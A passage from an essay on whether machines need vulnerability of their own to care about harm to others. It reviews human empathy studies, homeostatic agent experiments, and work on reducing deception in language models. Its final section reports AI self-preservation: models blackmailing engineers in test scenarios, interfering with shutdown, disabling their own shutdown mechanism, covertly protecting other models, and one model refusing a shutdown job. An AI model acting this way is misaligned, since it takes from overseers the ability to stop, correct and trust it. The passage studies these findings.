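| Placebo group against controls, 102 people (2015) | 0.79 lower | 0.52 lower | 0.44 lower |
| Naltrexone added to the placebo, 50 people (2015) | 0.62 higher | 0.70 higher | 0.63 higher |
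| Placebo group against controls, 90 people (2022) | Lower | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Naltrexone alone, 35 people (2026) | 0.43 lower | No significant difference | 0.36 lower |

In the 2026 experiment, people's own pain and their distress at someone else's pain still changed in the same direction, which gives some support for a link between them. But the sample was small and the result was the opposite of what the theory predicted, so it does not strongly confirm the theory. Braunstein and colleagues also suggest that the earlier volunteers may have guessed what the experimenters wanted, or that their own relief may have influenced how they judged the other person. They acknowledge that the placebo studies they rely on all come from their own laboratory in Vienna and that nobody outside it has replicated them yet.

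Paracetamol, a real painkiller, also seems to lower empathy for pain. *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain*, a Chinese study, found that a placebo reduced activity in a sensory part of the insula during empathy for pain. By contrast, *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* reports an experiment in which 45 people had a placebo gel on their right hand. The gel reduced pain in that hand, but they felt as much empathy in response to pictures of injured right hands as to pictures of injured left ones. So if there is a link between pain and empathy, it probably has more to do with how bad pain feels in general than with relating another person's pain to the same part of one's own body.

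More pain does not seem to bring more empathy either. According to *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, studies have found that people with chronic pain show weaker responses in the brain areas for bodily sensation when they watch others in pain. Aristotle similarly thought that people absorbed in their own troubles pity nobody.

Activity in the insula and mid-cingulate cortex during both our own pain and other people's doesn't mean that the brain is doing the same thing in each case. These regions also respond to almost anything striking. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* argues that finer patterns of activity can tell the two kinds of pain apart. It also observes that other people's pain is much easier to ignore than our own. Many people in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments were willing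 to give a stranger what they believed were severe shocks because a man in authority told them to, though they presumably knew how a shock feels.

### People who are hard to frighten

Studies of fear test moral judgement better, because psychologists have asked people who feel little fear whether it is acceptable to frighten others. Psychopathic traits include weak fear responses as well as weak empathy, guilt and remorse. These traits vary in degree across the whole population, so researchers can study them in people who have never been in prison.

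Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, ran three studies with 40, 39 and 51 people, mostly students and others from around Georgetown University. In the first, people judged whether it was acceptable to say each of a hundred things to someone, such as "You better watch your back". Those who scored higher on a psychopathy questionnaire found frightening remarks more acceptable (a correlation of 0.35). Psychopathy scores were not significantly related to the importance people gave to physical harm on another questionnaire.

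The volunteers also said how each remark would make them feel. High scorers were less likely to say that a threat would frighten them, and a statistical analysis suggested that this accounted for much of their tolerance of threats. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that people use something like the check, but it is fragile because it comes from forty people at one sitting and the result only just reached statistical significance.

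The other two studies separated fear from injury. In one story, a stranger in a park points at you and laughs, and you throw a rock at him. In the fear-only version, he sees you throw it and flinches, and the rock misses him by an inch. In the injury-only version, the rock hits him from behind before he notices anything. In the harmless version, the rock comes from behind and misses, and he walks on. People with low psychopathy scores thought frightening the man was worse than the harmless throw. People with high scores saw no significant moral difference between the two, although they condemned the throw that injured him about as firmly as the low scorers did.

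High scorers did not overlook the man's fear. They rated him about as frightened as everyone else did, so they apparently had the cognitive empathy to see his fear but gave it little moral weight. (The stories make the fear hard to miss, though, and might not reveal a subtler difficulty in recognising it.)

These findings are tentative. People with high psychopathy scores judged all the acts more acceptable, even the harmless ones. After correcting for this, the researchers found no simple relation between psychopathy scores and judgements about fear. The difference appeared when they split participants into high-scoring and low-scoring halves. It was statistically significant in the second study and just short of significance in the third. About three-quarters of the participants in these two studies were women, and none of the three samples consisted of offenders.

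The pattern fits Smith's theory quite well. Psychopathic people seem to find physical pain as unpleasant as others do, and they condemn causing injury, but they feel little fear and object less to frightening others. Cardinale and Marsh explain the judgments about injury in a way that is less in line with Smith's theory. They suggest that everyone learns that hitting people is wrong, so people who score high on psychopathy can rely on that rule, but no equally familiar rule forbids frightening someone without touching him.

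Cardinale and Marsh also quote a psychopathic sex offender who, when asked why he had no empathy for his frightened victims, replied, "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant." He seems to have compared their situation with his own experience, as the check requires. The comparison gave him a badly wrong answer because his experience of fear is so unusual, and he would have judged better by believing his victims.

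### Offenders who know right from wrong

Much of the older research on psychopathy tests whether psychopaths can tell moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most children think hitting is wrong even if a teacher permits it, but that talking in class is wrong only because of the rule. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes an influential study by James Blair, who found that patients legally classified as having psychopathic disorder struggled to make this distinction. That looked like evidence that people without normal feelings for others can't really grasp morality.

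But the patients may have been trying to make a good impression. Someone who hopes for release has a reason to call every breach of the rules terribly wrong, and will then seem unable to tell moral breaches from conventional ones. In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) therefore gave 109 prisoners a forced-choice version of the task that made this strategy useless. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners performed, although intelligence and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

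One weakness of the task is that it treats moral rules as serious, impossible for any authority to waive, and justified by the welfare of victims. *Psychopaths and blame* points out that these features often don't occur together. Blocking the entrance to a motorway at rush hour is arguably worse than pinching someone, even though pinching hurts the victim, and boxers can waive their right not to be punched. Passing the task shows that a prisoner can sort acts as most people do, but not that he understands why the sorting matters, and still less that he will act on it.

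Later work has not settled what psychopathic people lack. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study in which some American online workers said what they personally found acceptable and others said what society would accept. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in what they think other people's standards are. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that separate components of psychopathy have opposite effects on moral decisions, which may be why earlier studies that used one overall score produced conflicting results.

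The prisoners matter to the dispute about machines mainly as evidence that a person can have a normal idea of what is wrong and do it anyway.

### Autistic people and harm by accident

*Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*, a review of moral judgement in clinical groups, reports that psychopathic people generally have no trouble working out what others think, at least where emotions aren't involved. Many autistic people do have trouble with this, and Kennett took their evident concern to do the right thing as a sign that morality does not depend on empathy.

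Experiments partly support her. In *Morality in the Autistic Child* (1996), Blair gave autistic children the moral and conventional task. They distinguished moral from conventional transgressions, even if they had failed standard tests of understanding what another person believes. The groups were small, and the objections to the task apply here too.

Moral judgment still depends on reading other people in some cases. Moran and colleagues (2011), in *Impaired Theory of Mind for Moral Judgment in High-Functioning Autism*, asked a small group of autistic adults about stories in which someone causes harm by accident, or intends harm and fails. They agreed with other adults about deliberate and attempted harm, but were less inclined to excuse accidents. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong tablets because the pharmacist mislabelled the bottle, a fair judge has to consider what she believed. The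 autistic adults in the study cared about the harm but gave less weight to innocent beliefs like hers.

These findings show that moral concern is distinct from skill at reading minds, but not that it can exist without feeling. Autistic people feel pain and fear, and many say that other people's distress overwhelms them, so they are not a good human model of an unfeeling machine.

### A help, a motive or a requirement

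The strongest case for having experiences of one's own is that they *help* in judging harm to others. People who have never felt pain underrate injuries when the victim shows no reaction, and people who feel little fear seem to underrate how wrong it is to cause fear. Yet the patients in Paris, who had never felt pain, judged it from descriptions and faces about as well as other people did, and the more empathic among them also did better at judging it from the silent clips. So one's own experience helps most when other information is missing.

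The evidence that it supplies a *motive* is weaker. In the experiment with the handle, people who found the other person's shocks more unpleasant to watch helped somewhat more (a correlation of 0.22), but how much their own shocks hurt had almost no relation to how much they helped (0.03). Whether people help seems to depend on whether another's pain troubles them, and this varies a great deal among people who can all be hurt. These results fit Nussbaum's concern for the other person better than Aristotle's thought that the same could happen to oneself, though one correlation from ninety students is weak evidence.

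These patients are evidence against the idea that people must have felt a particular kind of harm to recognise it. These methods can't show whether people must have felt at least some kind of harm. Even if doctors found a person who had never had a good or bad feeling, she would differ from the rest of us in so many ways that it would be hard to tell which difference explained her judgments.

### Why people may be a poor guide to machines

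Findings that people do worse without some capacity apply to minds that normally develop with it. Children usually learn early what a burn is by getting one, and much of what they later learn about other people's injuries builds on that, so missing the first step impairs the later ones. These findings don't show whether a machine that developed differently would also do worse without that capacity.

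A language model learns in a different order, starting with what enormous numbers of people have written about burns, including many who had just been burned. The Paris patients did well when the researchers described injuries in words, so models might do well there too, and have more difficulty with a silent video of a hand in a car door. Researchers could test this directly by showing a model the same clips, and they would learn more about models that way than from any further study of patients.

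The encouraging findings may not apply to machines either. The patients who judged injuries well without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction were the ones with the most emotional empathy, which a machine without feelings would lack. It would need a substitute, such as medical knowledge about which injuries hurt. People can manage without feeling pain, but that doesn't guarantee that a machine could manage without feeling anything.

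The placebo experiments are probably the least useful guide for engineers who want to build vulnerable machines. If a fake painkiller does reduce empathy, it does so because the human brain already connects a person's own pain with the pain she sees in others. Evolution and upbringing made that connection, but an engineer would have to add it to a soft-skinned robot.

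## What experiments with vulnerable artificial agents show

Researchers have added that kind of connection to simulated agents. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) gave one agent food and another none, and studied when the first would share. (Kingson Man also proposed soft-skinned robots with Damasio.) They took the idea from studies of capuchin monkeys, which will share food through a mesh when only one can reach it.

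### One agent with food and one without

The agent with the food is called the Possessor and the other the Partner. Each has an energy state that is either High or Low. At every step, a High state has a 10% chance of dropping to Low, and it then stays Low until the agent gets food. The run ends early if either agent stays hungry for ten steps, and otherwise lasts 2,000 steps. The Partner can do nothing. The Possessor either eats, which restores its own energy, or passes the food, which restores the Partner's. (The main text of the 2024 paper says that passing restores the Possessor's energy, but this is a slip, as its appendix and a later version of the paper make clear.)

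The Possessor learns by reinforcement, and its reward is the fall in its drive from one step to the next:

*rₜ₊₁ = β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)*

Here *D* is the drive and *β* is a scaling constant. Yoshida and Man set the drive to −ln 0.95 (about 0.05) when the agent is fed and −ln 0.05 (about 3.00) when it is hungry.

They compared four versions of the Possessor:

- With *no empathy*, it senses only its own energy, and only its own energy affects its drive.
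- With *cognitive empathy*, it can also see the Partner's energy, but its drive is still only its own.
- With *affective empathy*, it can't see the Partner's energy, but the Partner's hunger raises its drive.
- With *full empathy*, it can see the Partner's energy, and the Partner's hunger raises its drive.

In the last two versions the drive is

*D = D(possessor) + w × D(partner), with w = 0.5,*

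so the Partner's hunger counts half as much as the Possessor's own.

Yoshida and Man trained each version twenty times. The Possessor learned to keep both agents fed only in versions where the drives were coupled. Without coupling, a Possessor that could see the Partner was starving behaved much like one that could not see the Partner's energy.

Seeing the Partner's energy did help once the coupling was in place. With affective empathy alone, the Possessor could not tell when the Partner was hungry, so it passed food very often and gave the Partner more than it needed. With full empathy, the Possessor passed food mainly when the Partner was hungry.

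### Working out the rewards

A simplified example makes it easier to see why this happened. It sets *β* to 1 and the drive to 0 for a fed agent and 1 for a hungry one, and for now it ignores the chance that a fed agent becomes hungry. The table gives the Possessor's reward for each action.

| Who is hungry | Action | Own drive only | Coupled drive | Partner's drive only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the Partner | Eat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
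| Only the Partner | Pass | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | Eat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | Pass | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If only the Partner is hungry, the Possessor's coupled drive starts at 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Passing the food reduces it to 0, which gives a reward of 0.5. Without coupling, passing gives no reward. If both are hungry, the coupled drive starts at 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Eating reduces it to 0.5, for a reward of 1, while passing reduces it to 1, for a reward of 0.5, so the Possessor eats first and then feeds the Partner.

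When only the Partner is hungry, the uncoupled Possessor prefers to eat because eating guarantees that it is fed at the next step. Passing leaves it with a 10% chance of becoming hungry, an average loss of 0.1. Passing is therefore worth −0.1 without coupling and 0.4 with it. Yoshida and Man worked out from the rules that an uncoupled Possessor does best by always eating. It is therefore unsurprising that the first two versions failed to share, though their failure does confirm that seeing another's need is not in itself a reason to relieve it.

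The last column of the table removes the Possessor's own hunger from its drive. Yoshida and Man did not test this version, so the column is only a calculation from their formula. Passing still earns 0.5 whenever the Partner is hungry, even though nothing that happens to the Possessor now counts as good or bad for it. The Possessor's reason to share therefore comes from the coupling rather than from its own vulnerability. The only difference its own hunger makes in the table is that it eats first when both are hungry.

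The coupling is also hard to distinguish from an ordinary instruction to help. Under the coupled drive, the Possessor's reward is its own improvement plus half of the Partner's. A designer could have written the same formula without thinking about homeostasis, as a bonus for feeding the Partner. Yoshida and Man say that the Partner's distress affects the Possessor's own well-being. That is a fair description of the formula, but the Possessor would behave identically if the added term were described as a bonus.

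The designers also choose *w*, which sets how much the Partner matters to the Possessor. With *w* at 0.5, the Possessor looks after itself first, and with *w* above 1 it would give away its food while hungry. An agent can't work out from its own vulnerability which of these is right.

### When hunger stops an agent from moving

In the food-sharing task, a hungry Possessor can eat as easily as a fed one, so it is not vulnerable even by Yoshida and Man's own definition, which is the usual one in engineering. They also tried two larger environments, one of which does meet the definition.

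One setup is a corridor of five squares, with the Partner stuck at the left end and the food at the right. The Possessor has to fetch the food, carry it to the Partner and hand it over. Energy is now a continuous quantity with an ideal level of 0. It falls by 0.003 at each step and rises by 0.1 with each meal. The run ends if either agent's energy goes below −1 or above 1, so overfeeding can also be fatal. The drive is the square of the distance from 0. Again, only coupled Possessors learned to feed the Partner, and the coupled ones that couldn't see its energy fed it rather indiscriminately.

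The other environment is an open field where both agents can move, find food and share it. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move, so it will starve unless the other brings it food. Each agent also has a 0.05% chance per step of an accident that strands it immediately. Both agents are vulnerable in the full engineering sense, and either may need the other to rescue it, but they learned to rescue each other only when their drives were coupled.

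Both agents in the field used the same neural network, which learned from the experience of the stranded agent as well as that of the agent that could have helped. This did not make the agents kinder, although Rousseau's tutor would have expected it to.

This counts against Christov-Moore and colleagues' hope that agents with a precarious existence will come to protect one another because it is useful, but it is not a very strong test. Each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps. Yoshida and Man's settings discounted future rewards by 1% per step, so a reward 500 steps away counted for less than 1% of an immediate one. Agents therefore had almost nothing to gain from helping another agent that may return the favour much later. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that their agents must look far ahead, and nobody has yet shown what far-sighted agents in this field would do.

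### Reading the Partner's expression

In these experiments the simulator gave the Possessor the Partner's exact energy level, which no real robot would have. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, therefore gave each agent an outward "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed network, identical in both agents, generated from its energy level. The Possessor could observe both its own energy level and its own expression, so it learned to infer the first from the second. It then used this to estimate the Partner's energy level from the Partner's expression.

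This is fairly close to the check, because the Possessor uses its own condition to judge the Partner's. The table shows the average number of steps both agents survived in the corridor after training, over twenty runs. Where it gives two figures, Yoshida and Man tested two versions, in which the Possessor observed either the Partner's raw expression or an energy level worked out from it.

| Possessor | Trained to read expressions | Not trained |
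|---|---|---|
| Observes the Partner, no coupling | 356 and 342 | 368 and 295 |
| Coupled, does not observe the Partner separately | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Coupled and observes the Partner | 2,625 and 2,812 | 1,125 and 1,182 |

An unfed agent's level falls by 0.003 per step, so it takes about 333 steps to drop from the ideal to −1. Runs with uncoupled Possessors lasted about that long, so the Possessors were evidently letting the Partner starve, whether or not they had learned to read its expression.

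Learning to read expressions made coupled Possessors better carers. This is a reason to give a machine states of its own, since they provide examples to learn from, but their loss does not have to harm it. A Possessor could learn the same thing from an energy reading that had no effect on how it worked. A designer who had records of the Partner's energy and expressions could train the Possessor on those instead.

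The method relies on the two agents expressing hunger in the same way. A care robot that interpreted an old man's face by its own battery warnings would be guessing, because the two don't express hunger alike. In the corridor, coupled Possessors kept the Partner alive much longer than uncoupled ones even when their reading of its expression was essentially random. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and say that it needs further experiments.

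### An independent version with no learning

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, reproduced the main result in a smaller system. The agent follows fixed rules and doesn't learn. It predicts how each available sequence of actions would affect its internal state and chooses the sequence with the best predicted score.

In one task, the agent has a single item of food and an energy of 0.55, while its partner has an energy of 0.20. The weight on the partner's distress, λ, does the same job as *w*. When λ is 0, the agent eats the food whether or not it has access to the partner's state, and it finishes with an energy of 0.79, while the partner finishes with 0.19. The agent starts giving the food away only when λ reaches about 0.91, which means the partner's distress counts for nearly as much as its own. At 0.95, the value Sanyal used, the agent finishes with 0.54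 and the partner with 0.44.

In a corridor task, the coupled agent fetched food and handed it to its partner at step 9 of 18. The agent stopped helping when Sanyal switched off the coupling or gave the agent an incorrect reading of the partner's energy. With the incorrect reading, the partner was still just as hungry, so the agent was responding to the signal rather than to the partner's condition. A care robot with a faulty microphone could ignore a groaning patient for the same reason.

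In Yoshida and Man's tasks, the Partner's death ended the run for both agents, so an agent might also have fed the Partner just to keep the run going. Sanyal's design removes this explanation, because the coupled agent still helps even though its run would continue if the partner died.

Coupling was not always enough, though. When moving and staying alive used little energy, the agent helped at every λ from 0.25 to 1. When they used more energy, it did not help at any λ Sanyal tried. In this system, the partner's state can affect the score only through the coupling, so Sanyal does not claim that the agent has empathy or that observation could never lead to helping in a richer system.

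Sanyal claims that the coupling is more than a relabeled reward for helping, because the partner's distress enters the agent's regulation of its own energy before the agent scores its options. This is true of much of the calculation, but one of the four terms in the score is the coupled distress itself, with a weight of −0.4. The partner's hunger therefore also lowers the score directly, as a term for the partner's welfare would.

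### Robots that predict harm to others

Winfield's robots reach a similar result without a drive. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes the original version of the robot that turns a "human" away from a hole. The robot's "consequence engine" repeats its simulations every half second, according to an article on Robohub. The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and blocks actions with bad predicted outcomes.

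Winfield (2014) thought that even minimally ethical robots could be useful, but did not claim that the robot was ethical in a sense a philosopher would accept. Dennis and colleagues checked a version of the robot's reasoning by rebuilding the problem on a five-by-five grid and having a computer work through every possible course of events. They proved that a human did not fall into the hole if the robot believed that he was in danger and that it had a safe path to him. They could not prove that humans never fell in, because the hole was sometimes between them and the robot.

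A later experiment shows that little of this mechanism is specifically ethical. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) used two 60-centimetre humanoid robots, one of which played a human. The robot playing the human had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other robot knew the answer and could do nothing, go to either button itself, or point to either one. It predicted where both robots would end up under each option.

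The program gave each outcome a desirability between 0 and 1 for the human and another for the robot, using the formula

*q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))),*

where *d* is the distance in metres from the wrong button at the end. Someone standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08 and someone a metre away from it scores above 0.99. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the one line of the program that decided which score counted:

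- When only the human's score counted, the robot waved her away from the wrong button and pointed to the right one.
- When only the robot's own score counted, it went to the correct button itself and ignored her.
- When the human's score counted negatively, it pointed her to the wrong button whenever she was heading for the right one.

All three robots could predict equally well how the game would turn out for themselves and others. The helpful robot ignored its own outcome, while the competitive one considered only its own. So this ability to predict is as useful for selfishness and malice as it is for ethics.

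The same change would work on Yoshida and Man's agents. If *w* were −0.5 instead of 0.5, the Possessor would be just as vulnerable as the helpful version, but its drive would fall as the Partner grew hungrier, so it would have a reason to starve the Partner.

The trials were very simple, and the "human" was a robot that always went where the other one pointed. A second Robohub article quotes a modest assessment that Winfield's design can take into account one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of an action.

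### Agents that know what being trapped is like

Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences came closer to running the check by having an agent learn about a misfortune from its own experience. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) bases its task on an old Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in.

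The agent moves around a small grid. It receives 1 point for reaching a goal, loses 0.01 for every step, and gets nothing for saving anyone. It can smash any vats next to it. If it steps into a vat, it is trapped until the episode ends. The designers made this possible so that the agent could share the experience of a trapped person.

The agent judges how good or bad a position is by using many imaginary versions of the grid, in which every outcome has a random value. Suppose that in one version the square under the vat is worth 0.4 and the best square on the grid is worth 0.9. An agent that can move may reach the better square, but a trapped one has to stay at 0.4. Being trapped therefore gets a low average rating across the versions, whatever the agent's actual goal is. The agent learns these values from its own movements.

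It then applies its values to the other person's position. The *empathy term* in its reward is

*average of (value of the other's position if I act − value of the other's position if I do nothing).*

Smashing an occupied vat raises this value, so the agent gets a reward for it. Another term penalises actions that worsen the agent's own position in the imaginary worlds, which discourages it from smashing vats needlessly. Tong and colleagues trained agents with and without each term in six layouts, four of which had a person in a vat.

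| Reward | Rescues with the vat on the shortest route | Rescues in the other three layouts | Empty vat left intact in the simplest layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 98.7% | 0% to 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Goal and damage penalty | 0.3% | 0% to 0.2% | 99.5% |
| Goal and empathy term | 100% | 99.8% to 100% | 0.7% |
| All three | 99.8% | 99.5% to 99.8% | 99.2% |

The goal-only agent saved people on its shortest route only because it was smashing its way through. It rarely made a detour to save someone, although it too could be trapped in a vat. The experience of being trapped helped the full agent work out what was bad for the person, but it acted on this only because the designers had put the empathy term in its reward.

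Tong and colleagues also compared their agent with an earlier design, Empathy DQN, which judges another's situation by the agent's own task. Empathy DQN saved people near its route but did poorly when it had to make a detour. Tong and colleagues' agent judges by random values instead, which is an improvement because the other person may want something quite different from what the agent wants.

But the values still measure only how many options someone has. If a child had climbed into the vat to hide from her brother, the agent would still smash it. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their environment is too simple to capture the complicated motives behind human altruism, and that the mechanism does not require the agent to understand human morality.

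### Training a model to treat itself and others alike

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried a version of this idea in language models, without any bodily state. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, they trained models to process sentences about themselves and sentences about other people in similar ways. They were inspired by research in which unusually altruistic people showed more overlap between their brain responses to their own distress and to other people's.

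The models were tested with a story about theft. In the story, the model and a burglar called Bob are in a house, and both want to steal an expensive item. Only the model knows which room contains it and which contains a cheap one. Bob asks where the expensive item is, and the model counts as deceptive if it sends him to the cheap one.

Carauleanu and colleagues wrote pairs of training sentences that differed only in whom they were about. For example, one sentence might say that the model plans to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself, while the other says that Bob plans to steal the item and the model has to suggest a room to him. They measured the model's internal activity on both sentences at one point in the network and trained the model to reduce the difference.

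Before training, the smallest model, Mistral 7B, deceived Bob 73.6% of the time, and two larger models, Gemma 2 27B and CalmeRys 78B, always did. Asking them to be honest made almost no difference. After training, the rates fell to 17.3% for Mistral, 9.4% for Gemma and 2.7% for CalmeRys. Scores on a general test of ability stayed about the same for Mistral and fell by around 5% for the others. The abstract of a workshop version, also called *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, reports a fall from 95.2% to 15.9% for Mistral, so its initial rate of deception seems to depend on the details of the test.

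The training sentences closely resembled the test question. A thief who recommends a room to himself will choose the one with the valuable item, and a model that treats Bob's question as its own will give the same answer. The models may therefore have learned what to say about rooms and burglars rather than to be honest in general. When Carauleanu and colleagues changed the story to a treasure hunt, deception disappeared in the two larger models but remained at 99.7% in Mistral. In a story about escaping from a locked room, it fell to 59.2% in Mistral and to under 7% in the larger two.

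They also tried the method on simulated agents, one of which had learned to lure another into a trap. Training it for overlap made it behave much like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive, even though it was still rewarded for deception.

Some evidence suggests that overlap can also develop without direct training for it. In *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, a master's dissertation, Wyrick (2025) trained small networks on a cooperative game about a frog and a toad. When the game coupled the two animals, networks of a suitable size formed similar internal patterns for their own distress and the other animal's. They also developed a circuit for self-preservation, so the shared patterns did not replace concern for oneself.

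The language models in the burglar test had no energy to maintain and nothing to lose, yet bringing self and other closer together changed how they treated Bob. This is further evidence that linking self and other can affect an agent's behaviour even if the agent isn't vulnerable. It is weaker evidence about ethics, because the honest answer tells a burglar where to find something worth stealing, and a decent person might well lie to him.

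Too much overlap could also make an agent worse at helping. Carauleanu and colleagues tested whether the models could still distinguish what Bob believed from what the models themselves had seen, and found accuracies of 100%, 100% and 95.2%. They did not test whether the models could distinguish what Bob needed from what the models would need in his place, which a care robot has to do whenever it runs a patient's bath.

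## Whether vulnerable machines would be safe, and whether they could be wronged

Suppose engineers build a care robot with a vulnerable well-being that is linked to the well-being of the residents. The staff notice that it has been giving a woman her tablets twice, so they decide to switch it off. If the robot is designed so that being switched off harms it, it has a reason to stop them. And if it can feel that harm, the staff may have to consider whether they are wronging it.

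### Why a chess robot would resist being unplugged

Steve Omohundro's argument about "basic drives" implies that a machine doesn't need a vulnerable well-being to resist being switched off. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk about his paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If the robot can foresee that being unplugged would end its chess playing, and it chooses whatever leads to the most good chess, it will try to prevent anyone from unplugging it. By the same reasoning, it will try to copy itself, acquire resources and stop anyone from changing its goal. In the paper, Omohundro predicted that these tendencies would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted".

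In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro responds to critics who said that his reasoning applied only to emotional systems. He argues that a chess-playing robot doesn't have to fear anything and only has to work out that unplugged robots don't play chess. He admits a few exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off, but thinks that most real systems won't have goals like that. He still thinks people should build autonomous machines, and has seen no evidence that giving them safe goals is extremely hard.

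The more a shutdown would set back a machine's goal, the more reason the machine has to resist it. Suppose the care robot's only goal is that residents get their tablets, and it has 1,000 deliveries left to make. If nobody would replace it, switching it off would mean 1,000 missed deliveries. If a newer robot would make 990 of them, only ten would be missed, and resisting wouldn't be worthwhile if the struggle delayed twenty. After the last delivery, switching the robot off wouldn't set back its goal at all.

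Suppose the designers also make the robot value its own survival as much as 500 deliveries. Being switched off would then mean losing the equivalent of 510 deliveries if a newer robot took over, and 500 even if the robot had finished its work. So a survival goal makes the most difference when the task itself gives the robot little reason to resist being switched off. Unfortunately, machines are most often switched off in these situations.

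### Whether vulnerability has to include a survival goal

Man and Damasio want robots' overriding goal to be staying alive, so their design has this problem. So does the proposal by Christov-Moore and colleagues that an agent should maximise its empowerment, because a switched-off robot has no empowerment.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning may be safer. The reward at each step is the fall in the agent's drive, so if we leave out the scaling constant and the discount on later rewards, the rewards add up to

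*total reward = drive now − drive at the end.*

A robot with a full battery has a drive of 0. A drive can't go below 0, so the robot's total from then on can't be more than 0, and it gets exactly 0 if someone switches it off at once. The formula therefore gives it no reason to resist being switched off. If its battery is half empty and its drive is 0.5, it has a reason to charge first but no reason to stay on afterwards. A robot whose drive includes the residents' distress would also have a reason to help anyone in trouble before it shut down.

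The calculation suggests that a machine can be vulnerable in the engineering sense without having survival as a goal. But it is only a calculation, and training could still produce a robot that avoids being switched off, especially if its designers end every bad training run by shutting it down.

### Language models that resisted shutdown

Nobody designed today's language models to be vulnerable, yet some have resisted shutdown in tests. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe research their company, Anthropic, published in 2025, in which models from several companies sometimes acted very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers who were going to shut them down. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, also reported that some models interfered with a shutdown that would have stopped them finishing a set of maths problems, sometimes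 after being told to allow it.

This looks like what Omohundro predicted, and *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) notes that researchers have attributed such resistance to the models' pursuit of their tasks, not to self-awareness. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers an even simpler explanation, which is that the instructions were ambiguous. The company's researchers ran a version of the Palisade test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they told it beforehand to allow the shutdown, it complied immediately in 84% of runs. When they added that the shutdown mattered more than the maths, it complied in all 1,000 runs, even when they said a newer model would replace it. It also complied every time if the shutdown came after it had finished the maths. Two OpenAI models did the same.

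The results fit the robot with only tablets to deliver better than the robot that values its survival, because the resistance disappeared when the work was done. The researchers attributed the resistance to ambiguous instructions, though they did not rule out a mild preference for survival. They also found that the model often suspected the shutdown was part of a puzzle, so its behaviour may be weak evidence of what it would do if it believed the threat was real.

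One reader of the Google DeepMind post objected that a model that resists shutdown because it would stop its task is doing what people worry about. The reader argued that clear instructions work only because current models give them more weight than finishing the task, and that developers can't write an instruction for every harmful shortcut. Another commenter replied that avoiding one shutdown to finish one task is different from a general tendency to survive. They largely agreed about what the models did, but disagreed about whether more capable models would extend the same reasoning to everything. Building in a survival goal would create that general tendency whether or not it would have emerged on its own.

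According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic instead blames the blackmail on internet text that portrays AI as "evil and self-preserving", and says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has passed the blackmail test. A perfect imitation of self-preservation harms the victim as much as the real thing, as The Next Web (2026) points out, but the cause affects how developers can fix the model. If the model learned to imitate bad examples, developers can train it on better ones. They could not remove a survival goal in the same way if the whole design depended on it.

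Models have also protected one another. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a study led by Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, in which seven models were given jobs that would lead to another model's shutdown. All seven sometimes tried to prevent the shutdown without being asked. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when another model was present and in 1% when it was alone.

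Researchers at Google DeepMind found that models almost stopped scheming to preserve themselves when their instructions no longer stressed the importance of the goal. Song told Kahn that her team's instructions hadn't stressed it, so that emphasis doesn't seem to explain her results. Her team doesn't know what caused them. The models could be playing a role, copying patterns in their training text, applying the idea of harm too broadly, or acting on a real motive to preserve one another.

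Most of the models acted covertly, but Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do the job and called the shutdown unethical. So its perfect score on the blackmail test didn't mean it would help switch off another model. Still, an open refusal is much easier to deal with than sabotage, because the staff know they have to find another way.

### Whether concern for others makes a robot safer

Proponents of vulnerable machines can reply that they have never proposed self-concern alone. Damasio wants an AI to treat harm to others as harm to itself, so a robot that was giving a woman double doses would lose something by continuing. If the robot counts its own shutdown as a loss of 1 and each unit of harm to a resident as a loss of 0.5, it should accept shutdown whenever staying on would cause more than two units of harm.

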